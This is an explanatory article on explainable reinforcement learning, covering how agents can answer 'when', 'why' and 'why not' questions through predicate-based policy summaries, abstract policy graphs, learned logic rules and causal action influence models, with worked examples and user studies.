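# Answering user questions about reinforcement learning agents, alone and in groups

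## What can a user ask a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to choose the actions that earn more reward over time. Engineers have used it to play video games, control robots, drive cars and choose drugs for patients. What the agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network, as numerical weights that people can't read as reasons for its actions. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such agents understandable. Some of its methods let people ask when an agent takes a certain action, why it took that action, and why it didn't take a different one.

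### A delivery robot on a grid

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a door on a grid two squares high and four squares wide. The robot starts in the lower left corner, and the door is in the lower right. The square east of the robot's starting position has a wet floor, while the upper row is dry. Each square the robot can occupy is a state, and its actions are the moves to a neighbouring square. The designer sets the rewards: −1 for an ordinary move, −9 for a move onto the wet square, where the robot might slip, and +20 for the move that reaches the door.

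Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one move later counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two moves later for 81%.

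From the corner the robot can go east or north. Going east takes it straight across in three moves, with rewards of −9, −1 and +20, which total −9 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 6.3 after discounting. Going north takes it along the dry upper row in five moves, with four rewards of −1 and then +20, which total about 9.7 after discounting. These totals are Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward it will get if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. This robot's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value, so it goes north.

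The robot does not start out with these numbers. In a common form of training it begins with arbitrary estimates, mostly takes the action that currently looks best, and now and then makes a random move. After each move it shifts its estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If all goes well, the estimates settle where they satisfy the Bellman equation:

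Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The delivery robot's moves always succeed, so each move has only one possible next state. The best Q-value in the square to the north is about 11.9, and −1 + 0.9 × 11.9 gives 9.7 again. A table can hold every Q-value for eight squares. A robot that works from camera images encounters far more states than any table can list, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

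### Why the numbers are not an answer

Someone waiting at the door sees the robot turn north, off the shortest route, and wants to know why. The answer "Because 9.7 is more than 6.3" is true but doesn't help, because it only restates that the robot ranks north above east, which its movement had already shown. The number 6.3 combines the wet floor, the travel time and the delivery into a single total, and nobody can recover the separate parts from it. A network's weights are even harder for a person to use.

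Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) points out that in a similar grid world with traps and a pursuing monster, the agent has only its coordinates and numerical rewards to go on. It has no concept of a pursuer to mention.

Mishra and colleagues describe a case in which seeing the Q-values does not help the user. Their simulated robot can hold two boxes but has learned to carry one at a time. An imagined user watches it pass a second box while it still has room for one, looks up the Q-values, and finds only a slightly lower value for picking the box up. The user then asks why the robot moved east instead. From the system's answers to this and a follow-up question, the user learns that the robot picks up a box only when it is holding nothing. The answers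 do not explain why a second box would lower the expected reward, which the user would need to know to correct the training.

### The kinds of question

The literature treats five kinds of question in the main. Put to the delivery robot, they are:

- "When do you go north?" The user names an action and wants the conditions under which the policy chooses it.
- "What do you do when the floor ahead is wet?" The user names the conditions and wants the action.
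- "Why did you go north?" The user wants the reason for one decision.
- "Why did you not go east?" The user names an alternative and wants to know what spoke against it.
- "Why do you go round by the upper row instead of straight across?" The user compares two whole courses of action.

Observing the policy in many states and describing the pattern is enough to answer the "when" and "what" questions, but not the "why" questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, ranks why-questions as the hardest to answer because they require counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if some action or condition had been different.

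Many systems answer a "why" question by describing when the agent takes an action. Mishra and colleagues' system answers "why" with a rule listing the conditions that led to the action. For "why not", it searches for the most similar state in which the policy would have taken the user's alternative, and shows the rules for the two actions side by side. Van der Waa and colleagues criticize an influential earlier method by Hayes and Shah (2017) for answering "why" questions this way, since it correlates conditions with actions and leaves out what the agent stands to gain or lose.

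### Which questions people ask

Researchers usually justify concentrating on "why" by citing Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), who studied applications that react to their surroundings and make decisions with a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. According to *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), the study found that users most often wanted answers to "why" and "why not" questions. Mishra and colleagues cite the same study as their reason for building their system around these questions.

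Penney and colleagues got a very different result. They showed ten pairs of experienced players a recorded match of the strategy game StarCraft II and told them, falsely, that one of the two players was an AI. Of the 202 questions participants asked each other while watching, 148 were about what was happening or had happened. Only 21 were "why did" or "why didn't" questions. The sample is lopsided, since two pairs asked 140 of the questions. Still, about half of professional commentators' explanations of comparable matches were also about "what".

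A larger collection of questions gave a similar result. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and gathered 1,893 questions. The most common type, at 21.4%, asked for details of what the robot had done, while why-questions made up 9.8%. Participants also rated how important each answer was to them, and why-questions ranked second from last. The highest-rated questions were about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure that it acted correctly, such as what happens if it drops a piece of clothing. The ratings may not carry over to daily use, because the participants were not living with a robot.

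Why-questions still matter. About half of those in the StarCraft study followed something the players had not expected, and two pairs who kept remarking that the play was standard asked none. People seem to ask "why" when an agent doesn't behave as they expected, which is rare in a short clip of a robot folding shirts and presumably more common with an agent that has learned odd habits. But the figures suggest that a system limited to why-questions would leave most questions unanswered. A system could answer many of the "what happened" questions from a good log of events. The highly rated questions about difficulties, however, are similar to "what do you do when Y?", so that question deserves more attention than it gets in the literature.

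### Fact and foil

Miller's central claim is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected instead. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice.

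The same problem arises with the delivery robot. The wet floor is a good answer to "Why did you go north?" if the user expected the robot to go east, but not if the user expected it to wait for the floor to dry. In that case, the answer has to mention the penalty for delay.

The contrast helps the designer of an explanation system, because a contrastive explanation need only name what differs between the fact and the foil. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture a beetle instead of a spider, whereas a full account of why it is a beetle would also have to cover eyes, wings and sting. A system loses this advantage if it prints two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, and leaves the user to find the difference.

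Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some come from plain curiosity and call for a full causal explanation. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) also distinguishes two kinds of contrast, "why this rather than that?", where the two could not both have happened, and "why this here, when something else happened in a similar situation?" A user who asks why the robot went north today but east yesterday is comparing two real events, so the explanation must identify what differed between the two days.

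In practice, people usually don't state the foil. Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected contained an explicit contrast. Human listeners infer the missing foil. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people short stories that ended in a why-question. One group picked the foil they thought the questioner had in mind, and other groups judged the same alternatives in other ways. Judgments of what could have happened instead, made by people who knew the outcome, best predicted the chosen foil (a correlation of 0.82). Similarity to the actual event (0.62) and what people had expected beforehand (0.58) predicted it less well.

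Language models were less reliable at this task. The four that Besch and Gerstenberg tested matched the most common human choice in 5 to 12 of the 15 stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the most recent, matched it in 10, while the older Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 12, so a newer model is not necessarily better at guessing the foil. For now, it is safer to have the user name the foil, as most methods for reinforcement learning agents require.

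### From one decision to a whole plan

A foil can be a single move or an entire alternative policy. Van der Waa and colleagues designed a method for alternative policies. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the moves the user proposed. The bonus is largest near the current state and shrinks with distance, so the resulting foil policy follows the user's suggestion for a while and then gradually returns to what the agent learned. A model of the environment simulates both policies, and classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to the monster". The explanation lists the terms that apply on only one of the two paths.

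In a pilot survey, 82 people saw sample explanations for a small grid world and tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of its next action. This is weak evidence because the best next move was mostly obvious in that grid, as the researchers note, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The survey also recorded only preferences and didn't test whether anyone understood the agent better.

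An explanation of one decision is called local, and an explanation of the whole policy is called global. "Why did you go north?" calls for a local explanation, and "When do you go north?" calls for a global one. A local answer can be right about one state but mislead a user who generalises from it. A global answer has to leave things out. For example, the system of Mishra and colleagues answers a "when" question with only the three rules that cover the most states.

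One way to make an agent understandable is to train a policy that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to do this and some of their drawbacks. One technique trains a soft decision tree and then converts its branches to yes-or-no tests, which reduces performance. Some readable formats also take users considerable effort to learn.

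The other option is to leave the finished policy alone and explain it afterwards. This works for agents that already exist, and most question-answering methods do it. The risk is that the explanation is not faithful, meaning it doesn't match how the agent actually behaves or decides. Milani and colleagues warn against after-the-fact rationalisations that sound plausible but have no basis in the agent's decision-making. Mishra and colleagues answer questions from a decision tree that imitates the policy. The tree agreed with the policy in at least 99% of cases, but they could fit it to every state they had extracted, which isn't possible for an agent with millions of states.

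Methods that query a finished policy build their answers mainly from abstract states, causal models or reward decomposition. An abstract state groups together all states in which the same predicates from a list are true. Predicates are yes-or-no statements in ordinary language, such as "the floor ahead is wet". Abstract states suit "when" and "what do you do when" questions, and "why not" questions that can be answered by naming a missing condition. Causal models record how the agent's actions change some things in the environment and how those changes affect others. They suit "why" and "why not" questions about what an action is meant to bring about. Reward decomposition splits the reward, and with it the Q-value, into named parts such as delivery, time and wet floor. It suits "why this and not that?" questions when the choice was a trade-off. Any of the three can be used to answer questions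 about a whole plan, once someone has worked out where the foil plan would have led.

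## How can an agent say when it acts and why it did not?

One way to find out when an agent does something is to record what it does in many situations and look for a pattern. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) automates this for robots that work alongside people. Its system answers "When do you do X?", "What do you do when Y?" and "Why didn't you do X?" in English sentences. The system only has to observe the robot's controller, so it works on hand-written code as well as on policies learned with a table or a neural network. Other researchers have since adapted it to teams of agents.

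### From a log to a sentence

A programmer marks the variables and functions that matter in the robot's software. While the robot works, the system logs the values of those variables whenever one of those functions runs. It turns the log into a graph in which the nodes are the recorded states and the edges are the actions that led from one state to the next, with a count of how often each occurred.

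The programmer also writes the predicates. Each is a small piece of code that returns true or false for a given state, together with a phrase such as "a human is nearby". The system can describe states only with these phrases.

A user's question has to fit a template, such as "When do you ___?", where the blank is the action to look up. For "When do you drive?", the system sorts the logged states into target states, in which driving was the most frequent action, and non-target states, which are all the others. This sorting is rough because a state in which the robot drove six times and waited four times counts as a driving state, and the answer omits the four waits.

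Next, the system evaluates every predicate in every state, which turns each state into a row of ones and zeros. States with the same row form one abstract state. The system then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying Boolean formulas, to find a short formula that is true for all target rows and false for all non-target rows. The formula combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not". The system puts the wording of the predicates that remain in the formula into the sentence template "I drive when ...".

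To answer "What do you do when a human is nearby?", the system instead collects the logged states in which that predicate is true and reports the actions the robot took in them.

### A worked example

Take a warehouse robot with three predicates: it has a part, it is at the delivery zone, and a human is nearby. It waits whenever a human is nearby. Otherwise it sets down its part if it has reached the delivery zone with one, and in all remaining cases it drives. A complete log gives this truth table:

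| Has part | At delivery zone | Human nearby | Most frequent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | drive |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | drive |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | drive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | set down part |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wait |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | wait |

A user asks, "When do you drive?" The target rows are 000, 010 and 100. The algorithm looks for pairs that differ in a single place, because the predicate in that place makes no difference to the result. Rows 000 and 010 differ only in whether the robot is at the delivery zone, so they merge into "no part, no human nearby". Rows 000 and 100 differ only in whether it has a part, so they merge into "not at the delivery zone, no human nearby". Rows 010 and 100 differ in two places and can't merge. When no more merging is possible, the algorithm picks the smallest set of merged conditions that covers every target row. Here it needs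 both, and the sentence reads:

"I drive when I have no part and no human is nearby, or when I am not at the delivery zone and no human is nearby."

That is correct but clumsy. A person would probably say "I drive unless a human is nearby or I've reached the delivery zone with a part", which means the same thing. The algorithm doesn't produce that sentence because it only builds lists of conditions joined by "or".

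Now suppose the log comes from a night shift, when nobody else was in the building. The last four rows have no entries. Boolean minimisers can treat such rows as true or false, whichever makes the formula shorter. If the algorithm counts row 001 and row 011 as driving states, they merge with 000 and 010 into the single condition "no part". In the same way, 001 and 101 merge with 000 and 100 into "not at the delivery zone". The new sentence is:

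"I drive when I have no part or when I am not at the delivery zone."

This is true of every state in the log. But it also implies that the robot drives when a person is standing next to it, which nobody has observed and which is false. The answer doesn't mention humans because there were none in the data, and a worker reading it can't tell that they were missing.

Counting all unseen rows as non-target rows would bring back the first sentence. That sentence happens to be right for this robot, but the same log would produce the same reassuring sentence about a robot that ignores people. A safer system would report which combinations never appeared in the log. Nine predicates allow 512 combinations, so a log of 200 actions would leave more than half of the rows empty. Most of these may be impossible, since a robot can't be in two places at once, but the minimiser can't distinguish an impossible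 combination from one that hasn't come up yet.

### Why it did not act

To answer "Why didn't you drive?", the system compares the present state with similar states in which the robot does drive. Suppose the robot has no part, is away from the delivery zone and has a human nearby (row 001). The robot drives in row 000, which differs only in that no human is nearby. It can therefore answer that it did not drive because a human is nearby, and add when it usually drives.

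More than one answer is possible when several driving states are equally near. If the robot is at the delivery zone with a part and a human nearby, two predicates have to change before it drives. The human has to leave, and the robot has to be either without the part or away from the zone. If a system picks only one of these states, its answer will mention either the part or the zone, which is true but incomplete.

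PolicyExplainer, a system by Mishra and colleagues, also answers "why not" from the most similar state. It measures similarity as the straight-line distance between lists of feature values, so a feature with values in the thousands will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1 unless someone rescales them. The units therefore matter in test cases such as their policy that recommends HIV drugs from cell counts, virus levels and immune response.

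### What the tests showed

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on a delivery task, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on a robot that inspects parts. In the inspection task, they injected a fault and asked the robot why it had not inspected a part. The robot named the missing condition and stated when it normally inspects parts. From this answer, a technician can learn where to start looking, but not why the condition was missing. The reason may lie in another robot.

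Mishra and colleagues later used an adapted version of Hayes and Shah's program as the baseline in a user study of PolicyExplainer, which draws each rule as a coloured line through the features that matter. Ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, read explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions from both systems. Several gave up on the baseline's text explanations because the sentences were too long. Among completed attempts, understanding a "why" answer took an average of 98 seconds with the text and 40 seconds with PolicyExplainer. For "when" questions, the times were almost the same, at about 56 seconds. All ten students preferred the graphics.

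The study is good evidence that long lists of conditions put readers off, but it is weaker as a comparison of methods. Participants said when they thought they had understood, and nobody checked whether they had. They were also comparing plain sentences with an interactive display that offered several other views of the agent.

With PolicyExplainer, nobody has to write predicates if the state already consists of features with readable names. Its decision tree finds the thresholds, and the system combines the tests along a branch into a range, such as a cell count between two values. Because the HIV task has continuous values, Mishra and colleagues reduced it to the 568 most important states that the agent encountered. A patient whose state falls between these may get an answer that nobody has checked.

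### Letting an algorithm form the groups

In Hayes and Shah's method, whoever writes the predicates also decides which states count as the same. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent's own value estimates decide. Their algorithm starts from recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed, and discards those in which the current policy would have acted differently. It groups the rest by action. Then it looks for yes-or-no features that make a large difference to the expected reward within a group, using the measure

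I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here q₀ is the average value of the group's states in which the feature is false, q₁ is the average where it is true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two kinds of state. Suppose the robot has a part in half of the states in which it drives, and those states are worth 12 on average while the others are worth 8. The importance of having a part is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, ignoring the sign. The algorithm repeatedly splits the group with the most important feature and stops when no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.

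The groups that remain are the abstract states. The algorithm counts how often the agent moves from one to another and draws these transitions as an abstracted policy graph. A user can follow the arrows to see what the agent will probably do several steps from now, which they couldn't learn from a sentence about when it drives.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated workshop, in which the agent makes an item from components that it has to make first. In workshops with 15 items, and therefore 32,768 states, the algorithm correctly determined whether a feature mattered to the agent in over 93% of cases when given transitions from 10% of the states, and in 98.7% when given transitions from 80%. The graphs also stayed small, because the number of abstract states grew more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion. Predictions of future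 actions were always right when nothing in the workshop was random. When using a component did not always consume it, they became gradually less accurate with each further step.

These conditions are favourable because the features were clean yes-or-no facts and the policies came from an exact planning method instead of a neural network. The importance measure also understates rare events. If only one state in a hundred has a wet floor, the square root is about 0.1, and a difference of 4 in value counts as only 0.4. With the threshold of 1 that Topin and Veloso used in the workshop, the wet floor would not appear in the graph.

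*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) forms the groups first and uses people's predicates only to name them. It records no more than 500 steps, then trains a decision tree to distinguish the recorded states from artificial points spread evenly over the range of possible values. The tree draws boundaries around the regions where recorded states are dense, and each region becomes an abstract state. Cutting the tree shorter merges regions, so users can choose how detailed the graph is. By default, CAPS picks the depth that best balances errors in the graph's estimates of value, uncertainty about which action the agent takes within a region, and the number of regions.

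A predicate is included in the label of an abstract state if it is true in more than a set share of the states there. The threshold prevents one unusual state from excluding a predicate that fits the others, but it means that the label can be false for some of the states it covers. In the pole-balancing task, Hayes and Shah's method produced no label for one group. CAPS described the same group as states in which the pole is upright, the cart is moving left or right, and the cart is on the left or in the middle. This label gives some information, but "moving left or right" excludes only a cart that stands still. McCalmon and colleagues describe Hayes and Shah's method as keeping only predicates that are true in every state of a group. However, the method's formulas can join alternatives with "or", so the comparison may understate what it can do.

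McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS on 120 online workers. They showed the workers a frame from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The workers had to find the matching node in a graph and predict the car's next action. The paper's abstract reports that 80% got both right with CAPS, against 10% with the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 responses per method on which workers spent the most time. Over all responses, the difference was still large, with 70% right using CAPS, 16% using the next best method and 3% using Topin and Veloso's graph.

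The labels probably explain most of this. Neither of the rival graphs described its nodes in words, and a worker who can't tell which node matches the picture has no chance of getting both answers right. The study shows that abstract states need descriptions, but showing that CAPS forms better ones would take a comparison in which all the graphs had labels.

### Learning rules instead of minimising formulas

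*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Boolean formula with logical rules that can contain variables and numbers. Its method searches for the shortest set of rules consistent with a collection of examples, one for each logged step. Each example lists the facts that were true at that moment, the action the agent took and the actions it could have taken but didn't. People still supply the predicates, but these can be more general than Hayes and Shah's. For example, "a shelf lies in this direction at this distance" is one predicate with two blanks, and the search works out which direction and what distance matter.

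One of the test environments is a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves that are due for delivery. A rule learned for one robot has it move forward when it is carrying nothing and such a shelf is at most one cell to the north. Rules like this are easy to read and look sensible, but at the end of training the rules accounted for just under 30% of the robots' actions, up from about 8% at the start. That figure is generous, because an action counts as accounted for if the rules would have produced it, even if they would have produced other actions too.

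The match varied by action. Rules for loading a shelf did much better than rules for moving, and they held up in larger warehouses. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because a robot can replace one with others, such as turning left three times instead of turning right once. It would therefore help to report the match for each action next to its rule, so that a user could rely on the answer to "When do you load?" and be wary of the answer to "When do you turn right?"

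*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turns a trained policy into a program in the logic language Prolog that can run in the agent's place. An algorithm runs the network on every reachable state, or on a sample if there are too many, records the highest-ranked action for each, and builds an ordered list of rules. The first rule whose conditions are met determines the action, so a reader has to remember that the fifth rule is used only when the conditions of the first four aren't met.

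Rules about relations between objects transferred well. In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, nine rules learned on an 8 × 8 grid also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, while decision trees that used absolute coordinates failed completely on the new sizes. Pole balancing has no such relations to use, since the agent observes only a few continuous measurements, and the rules earned less reward than decision trees in all fifteen training runs.

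A last stage edits the rules and keeps the changes that increase the reward. In one experiment, the edited program outperformed the original network in all fifteen runs. This is useful to someone who wants a readable controller, but it is a problem for understanding the network, because each successful edit makes the program behave differently from it. If the network still controls the robot, only the unedited rules can be used to answer questions about it.

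### The price of a longer list

All the methods that answer in words depend on someone choosing the words. Suppose the warehouse robot goes to recharge when its battery is low, and no predicate mentions the battery. The log will contain states with identical rows, and the robot will drive in some and recharge in others, so no formula can separate them. Generating predicates automatically doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting predicates may be hard to explain, as *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) points out. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues leave out games that the agent receives as pixels, because finding readable features in images was still an open problem.

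The computation needed for exact minimisation grows exponentially with the number of predicates, which limits the obvious remedy of writing more of them. With n predicates, the truth table has 2ⁿ rows. There are 3ⁿ possible "and" conditions, because each predicate can be required to be true, required to be false, or left out. Ten predicates give 1,024 rows and 59,049 conditions, while twenty give about a million rows and 3.5 billion conditions.

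Giving up exactness greatly reduces the computation needed. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) presents a coaching system that also describes groups of states to people. It computes the predicates in advance and accepts descriptions that cover slightly too many or too few states. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of predicates, and the tests used 100 of them. Topin and Veloso's algorithm also needs much less computation than exact minimisation, since its running time grows with the square of the number of features. Rule lists like Garrido-Merchán's still have this problem when they have to cut continuous measurements into intervals. If the network's decision depends on a mixture of several measurements, the number of rules can grow as Bᵈ⁻¹, where B is the number of intervals per measurement and d is the number of measurements. With ten intervals,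 going from four measurements to six multiplies the number of rules by about a hundred.

An approximate description is often good enough to answer a general question like "When do you drive?" It is riskier for "Why didn't you drive just now?", because an unusual situation that prompts such a question is likely to be a state that the approximation gets wrong.

### Conditions are not causes

A description can correctly predict when an agent acts and still be wrong about why. Veronese and colleagues learned rules for warehouse robots, including one in which a robot moves forward when it is carrying a shelf for delivery and another robot is somewhere to its east. The other robot may influence the decision to move, or it may just tend to be there when loaded robots head for the goal. The researchers scrambled the values of each predicate in turn and measured how much worse the rules then matched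 the robots' actions. Scrambling the positions of other robots did the least damage, so they concluded that this predicate could probably be dropped. However, the test measures how much the rules depend on a predicate, not how much the neural network does.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* similarly objects that answers from earlier graphs of this kind cover only immediate results and leave out what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, the answer "I drive when I have no part" doesn't mention that the robot is going to fetch one.

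More data of the same sort may not help, as the warehouse robot shows. Suppose a warning lamp comes on whenever a person enters, and the programmer adds the predicate "the lamp is on". In the log, the lamp is on exactly when a person is present. "I drive when no human is nearby" and "I drive when the lamp is off" then fit equally well and are equally short, so the minimiser has no basis for choosing between them. If the robot responds to the lamp, the first sentence will still match its behaviour until the bulb fails. Switching on the lamp in an empty warehouse would show whether the robot responds to the lamp or the person, but a log of normal operation contains no such test.

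## How can a causal model answer "why" and "why not"?

A causal model describes what would follow if someone set one variable to a new value and otherwise left the world alone. A person can use it to calculate the result of an experiment, such as switching on the warning lamp in an empty warehouse.

### Two equations for a gas grill

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill. Its knob can be off (0), low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The gas is either connected (1) or not (0), and the cook either presses the igniter (1) or doesn't (0). Two equations describe the flame:

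Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that set the value of a variable from its direct causes. For example, a model might have variables for the gas connection, the knob, the igniter, the gas level and the flame. When the gas is connected, the knob is on high and the igniter is pressed, the gas level and the flame are both 3. The gas level and the flame are endogenous, meaning the model determines their values. The connection, the knob and the igniter are exogenous, so their values come from outside the model. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

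The equations run only from cause to effect. To find out what would have happened with the knob on low, we replace 3 with 1 and calculate forwards, which gives a gas level of 1 and a flame of 1. Someone could also set the flame directly by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. To represent this, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1". The gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame does not affect its causes. Replacing an equation in this way is called an intervention. A formula fitted to a log of past barbecues could predict the flame from the gas level or the gas level from the flame equally well, but it would get the kerosene case wrong by inferring a new gas level from the new flame.

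### Tying causes to actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapted these models to reinforcement learning agents. Its running example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, where each side builds a base and an army to destroy the other. Nine variables describe the state, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and attack units, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an attack unit, and attack.

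In an action influence model, every causal arrow is tied to an action. For example, the number of attack units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains units. The equation F(depots, barracks) therefore gives the value of "attack units" under the action "train". A variable that several actions can change has a separate equation for each action. Variables with no outgoing arrows serve as the rewards, which here are destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

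To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the system starts at the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards. The chain runs from supply depots to attack units, then to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The complete explanation consists of this chain and the current values of its variables.

In a large graph such a chain could overwhelm the user, so Madumal and colleagues define a shorter, "minimally complete" explanation. It keeps the variable that the action changes, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards. The chain for the supply depot is already this short. If the graph also had an arrow from depots to barracks, the chain would run from depots through barracks and attack units to the rewards, and the short version would skip the barracks.

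The explanation keeps the end of the chain because McClure and Hilton (1997) found that people regard the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. It keeps the start because that is the immediate reason. This rule doesn't account for what the user already knows. An experienced player, for example, already knows that the aim is to destroy the enemy and may want to hear about the barracks instead.

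### Supply depots instead of barracks

Answering a "why not" question requires a second chain, for the action the user expected. Madumal and colleagues work through an example from the game in which the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks.

The system first records the actual values and finds the chain for building a depot. It then finds the chain for building barracks, which runs from barracks through attack units to the destroyed units and buildings. Next it fills in the values for the imagined case. By the definition in the paper, the variables that come before the foil action in the graph keep their present values, and the structural equations simulate those that come after it. The paper gives these numbers:

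| Variable | Actual value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Attack units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

Finally, the system compares the two sets of values and keeps only the value that differs, the number of supply depots. It adds the goals of the actual action and puts the result into a sentence template. The answer is roughly that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

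The example doesn't quite follow from the definition. Supply depots are not on the chain for building barracks, so simulating that chain should leave their number at 1. Building barracks should also raise the number of barracks, but it stays at 2. Elsewhere the paper calls 3 the optimal number of supply depots at that moment, and describes the simulated values as the conditions under which the agent would choose barracks. On that reading, the useful answer is "I have one supply depot, and I would build barracks if I had three." The template omits both numbers and any mention of barracks, so its sentence could just as well answer "Why did you build a supply depot?"

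### A person draws the graph, regression fills in the numbers

The agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions earn reward without learning how the environment works, so the equations have to come from somewhere else. Madumal and colleagues have a person draw the graph and a computer learn the equations while the agent trains.

The system stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws records at random and uses each one to adjust only the equations that belong to the action in it. A record in which the agent built a supply depot adjusts the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers, and no other. Any regression method will do. With linear regression, the equation for training units has the form

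Attack units = c₀ + c₁ × Supply depots + c₂ × Barracks

and the computer looks for the values of c₀, c₁ and c₂ that bring the predictions closest to what happened.

Madumal and colleagues argue that deciding which way the arrows point is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that the choice can be checked against data. That is plausible for nine variables in a game with published rules. But regression will also fit numbers to an arrow that shouldn't be there if the two variables rise and fall together, and it can't add an arrow that the person forgot.

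### Can the model predict the agent?

Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict an agent's next action in StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks, with a different learning algorithm for each agent. Each equation predicts the next value of one variable under one action. The program picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change from the variable's current value, on the assumption that the agent follows the best policy and will do whatever makes the most difference. As with PolicyExplainer's measure of similarity, the result depends on the units of the variables.

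With the best of three regression methods, accuracy ranged from 57% for a two-legged walking robot to 95% for StarCraft II. The walker's actions are continuous motor forces, which a model with a finite list of actions can't handle well. Training the equations took at most 0.14 seconds in any domain with linear regression, which was accurate enough in most of them, and up to 3.3 seconds with neural networks. The 95% figure is hard to judge because the results include no simple comparison, such as always guessing the agent's most common action.

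### What 120 people learned from the answers

The same researchers ran a study with 120 people recruited online, split into four groups of 30. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft agent. One group saw only the clips. The other three groups could also ask "why" or "why not" about any action and received a sentence with a diagram. One of these groups got answers from an older method, which explains an action by naming a relevant variable it is likely to increase. Another got answers from the action influence model, and the last from a detailed version of that model that broke actions into smaller steps.

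Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, for a maximum of 16.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

The standard version did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034). Counting "I don't know" as wrong hardly changed the averages, which correspond to about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with the causal answers and just over four with no explanation. The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline, so the extra steps did not help.

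Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. They rated the causal answers higher than the relevant-variable answers for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but did not report understanding the agent significantly better. Compared with the group that saw only the clips, ratings were significantly higher only for sufficient detail. None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, the lack of an effect on trust counts in the method's favor, because an explanation shouldn't make people trust a weak player.

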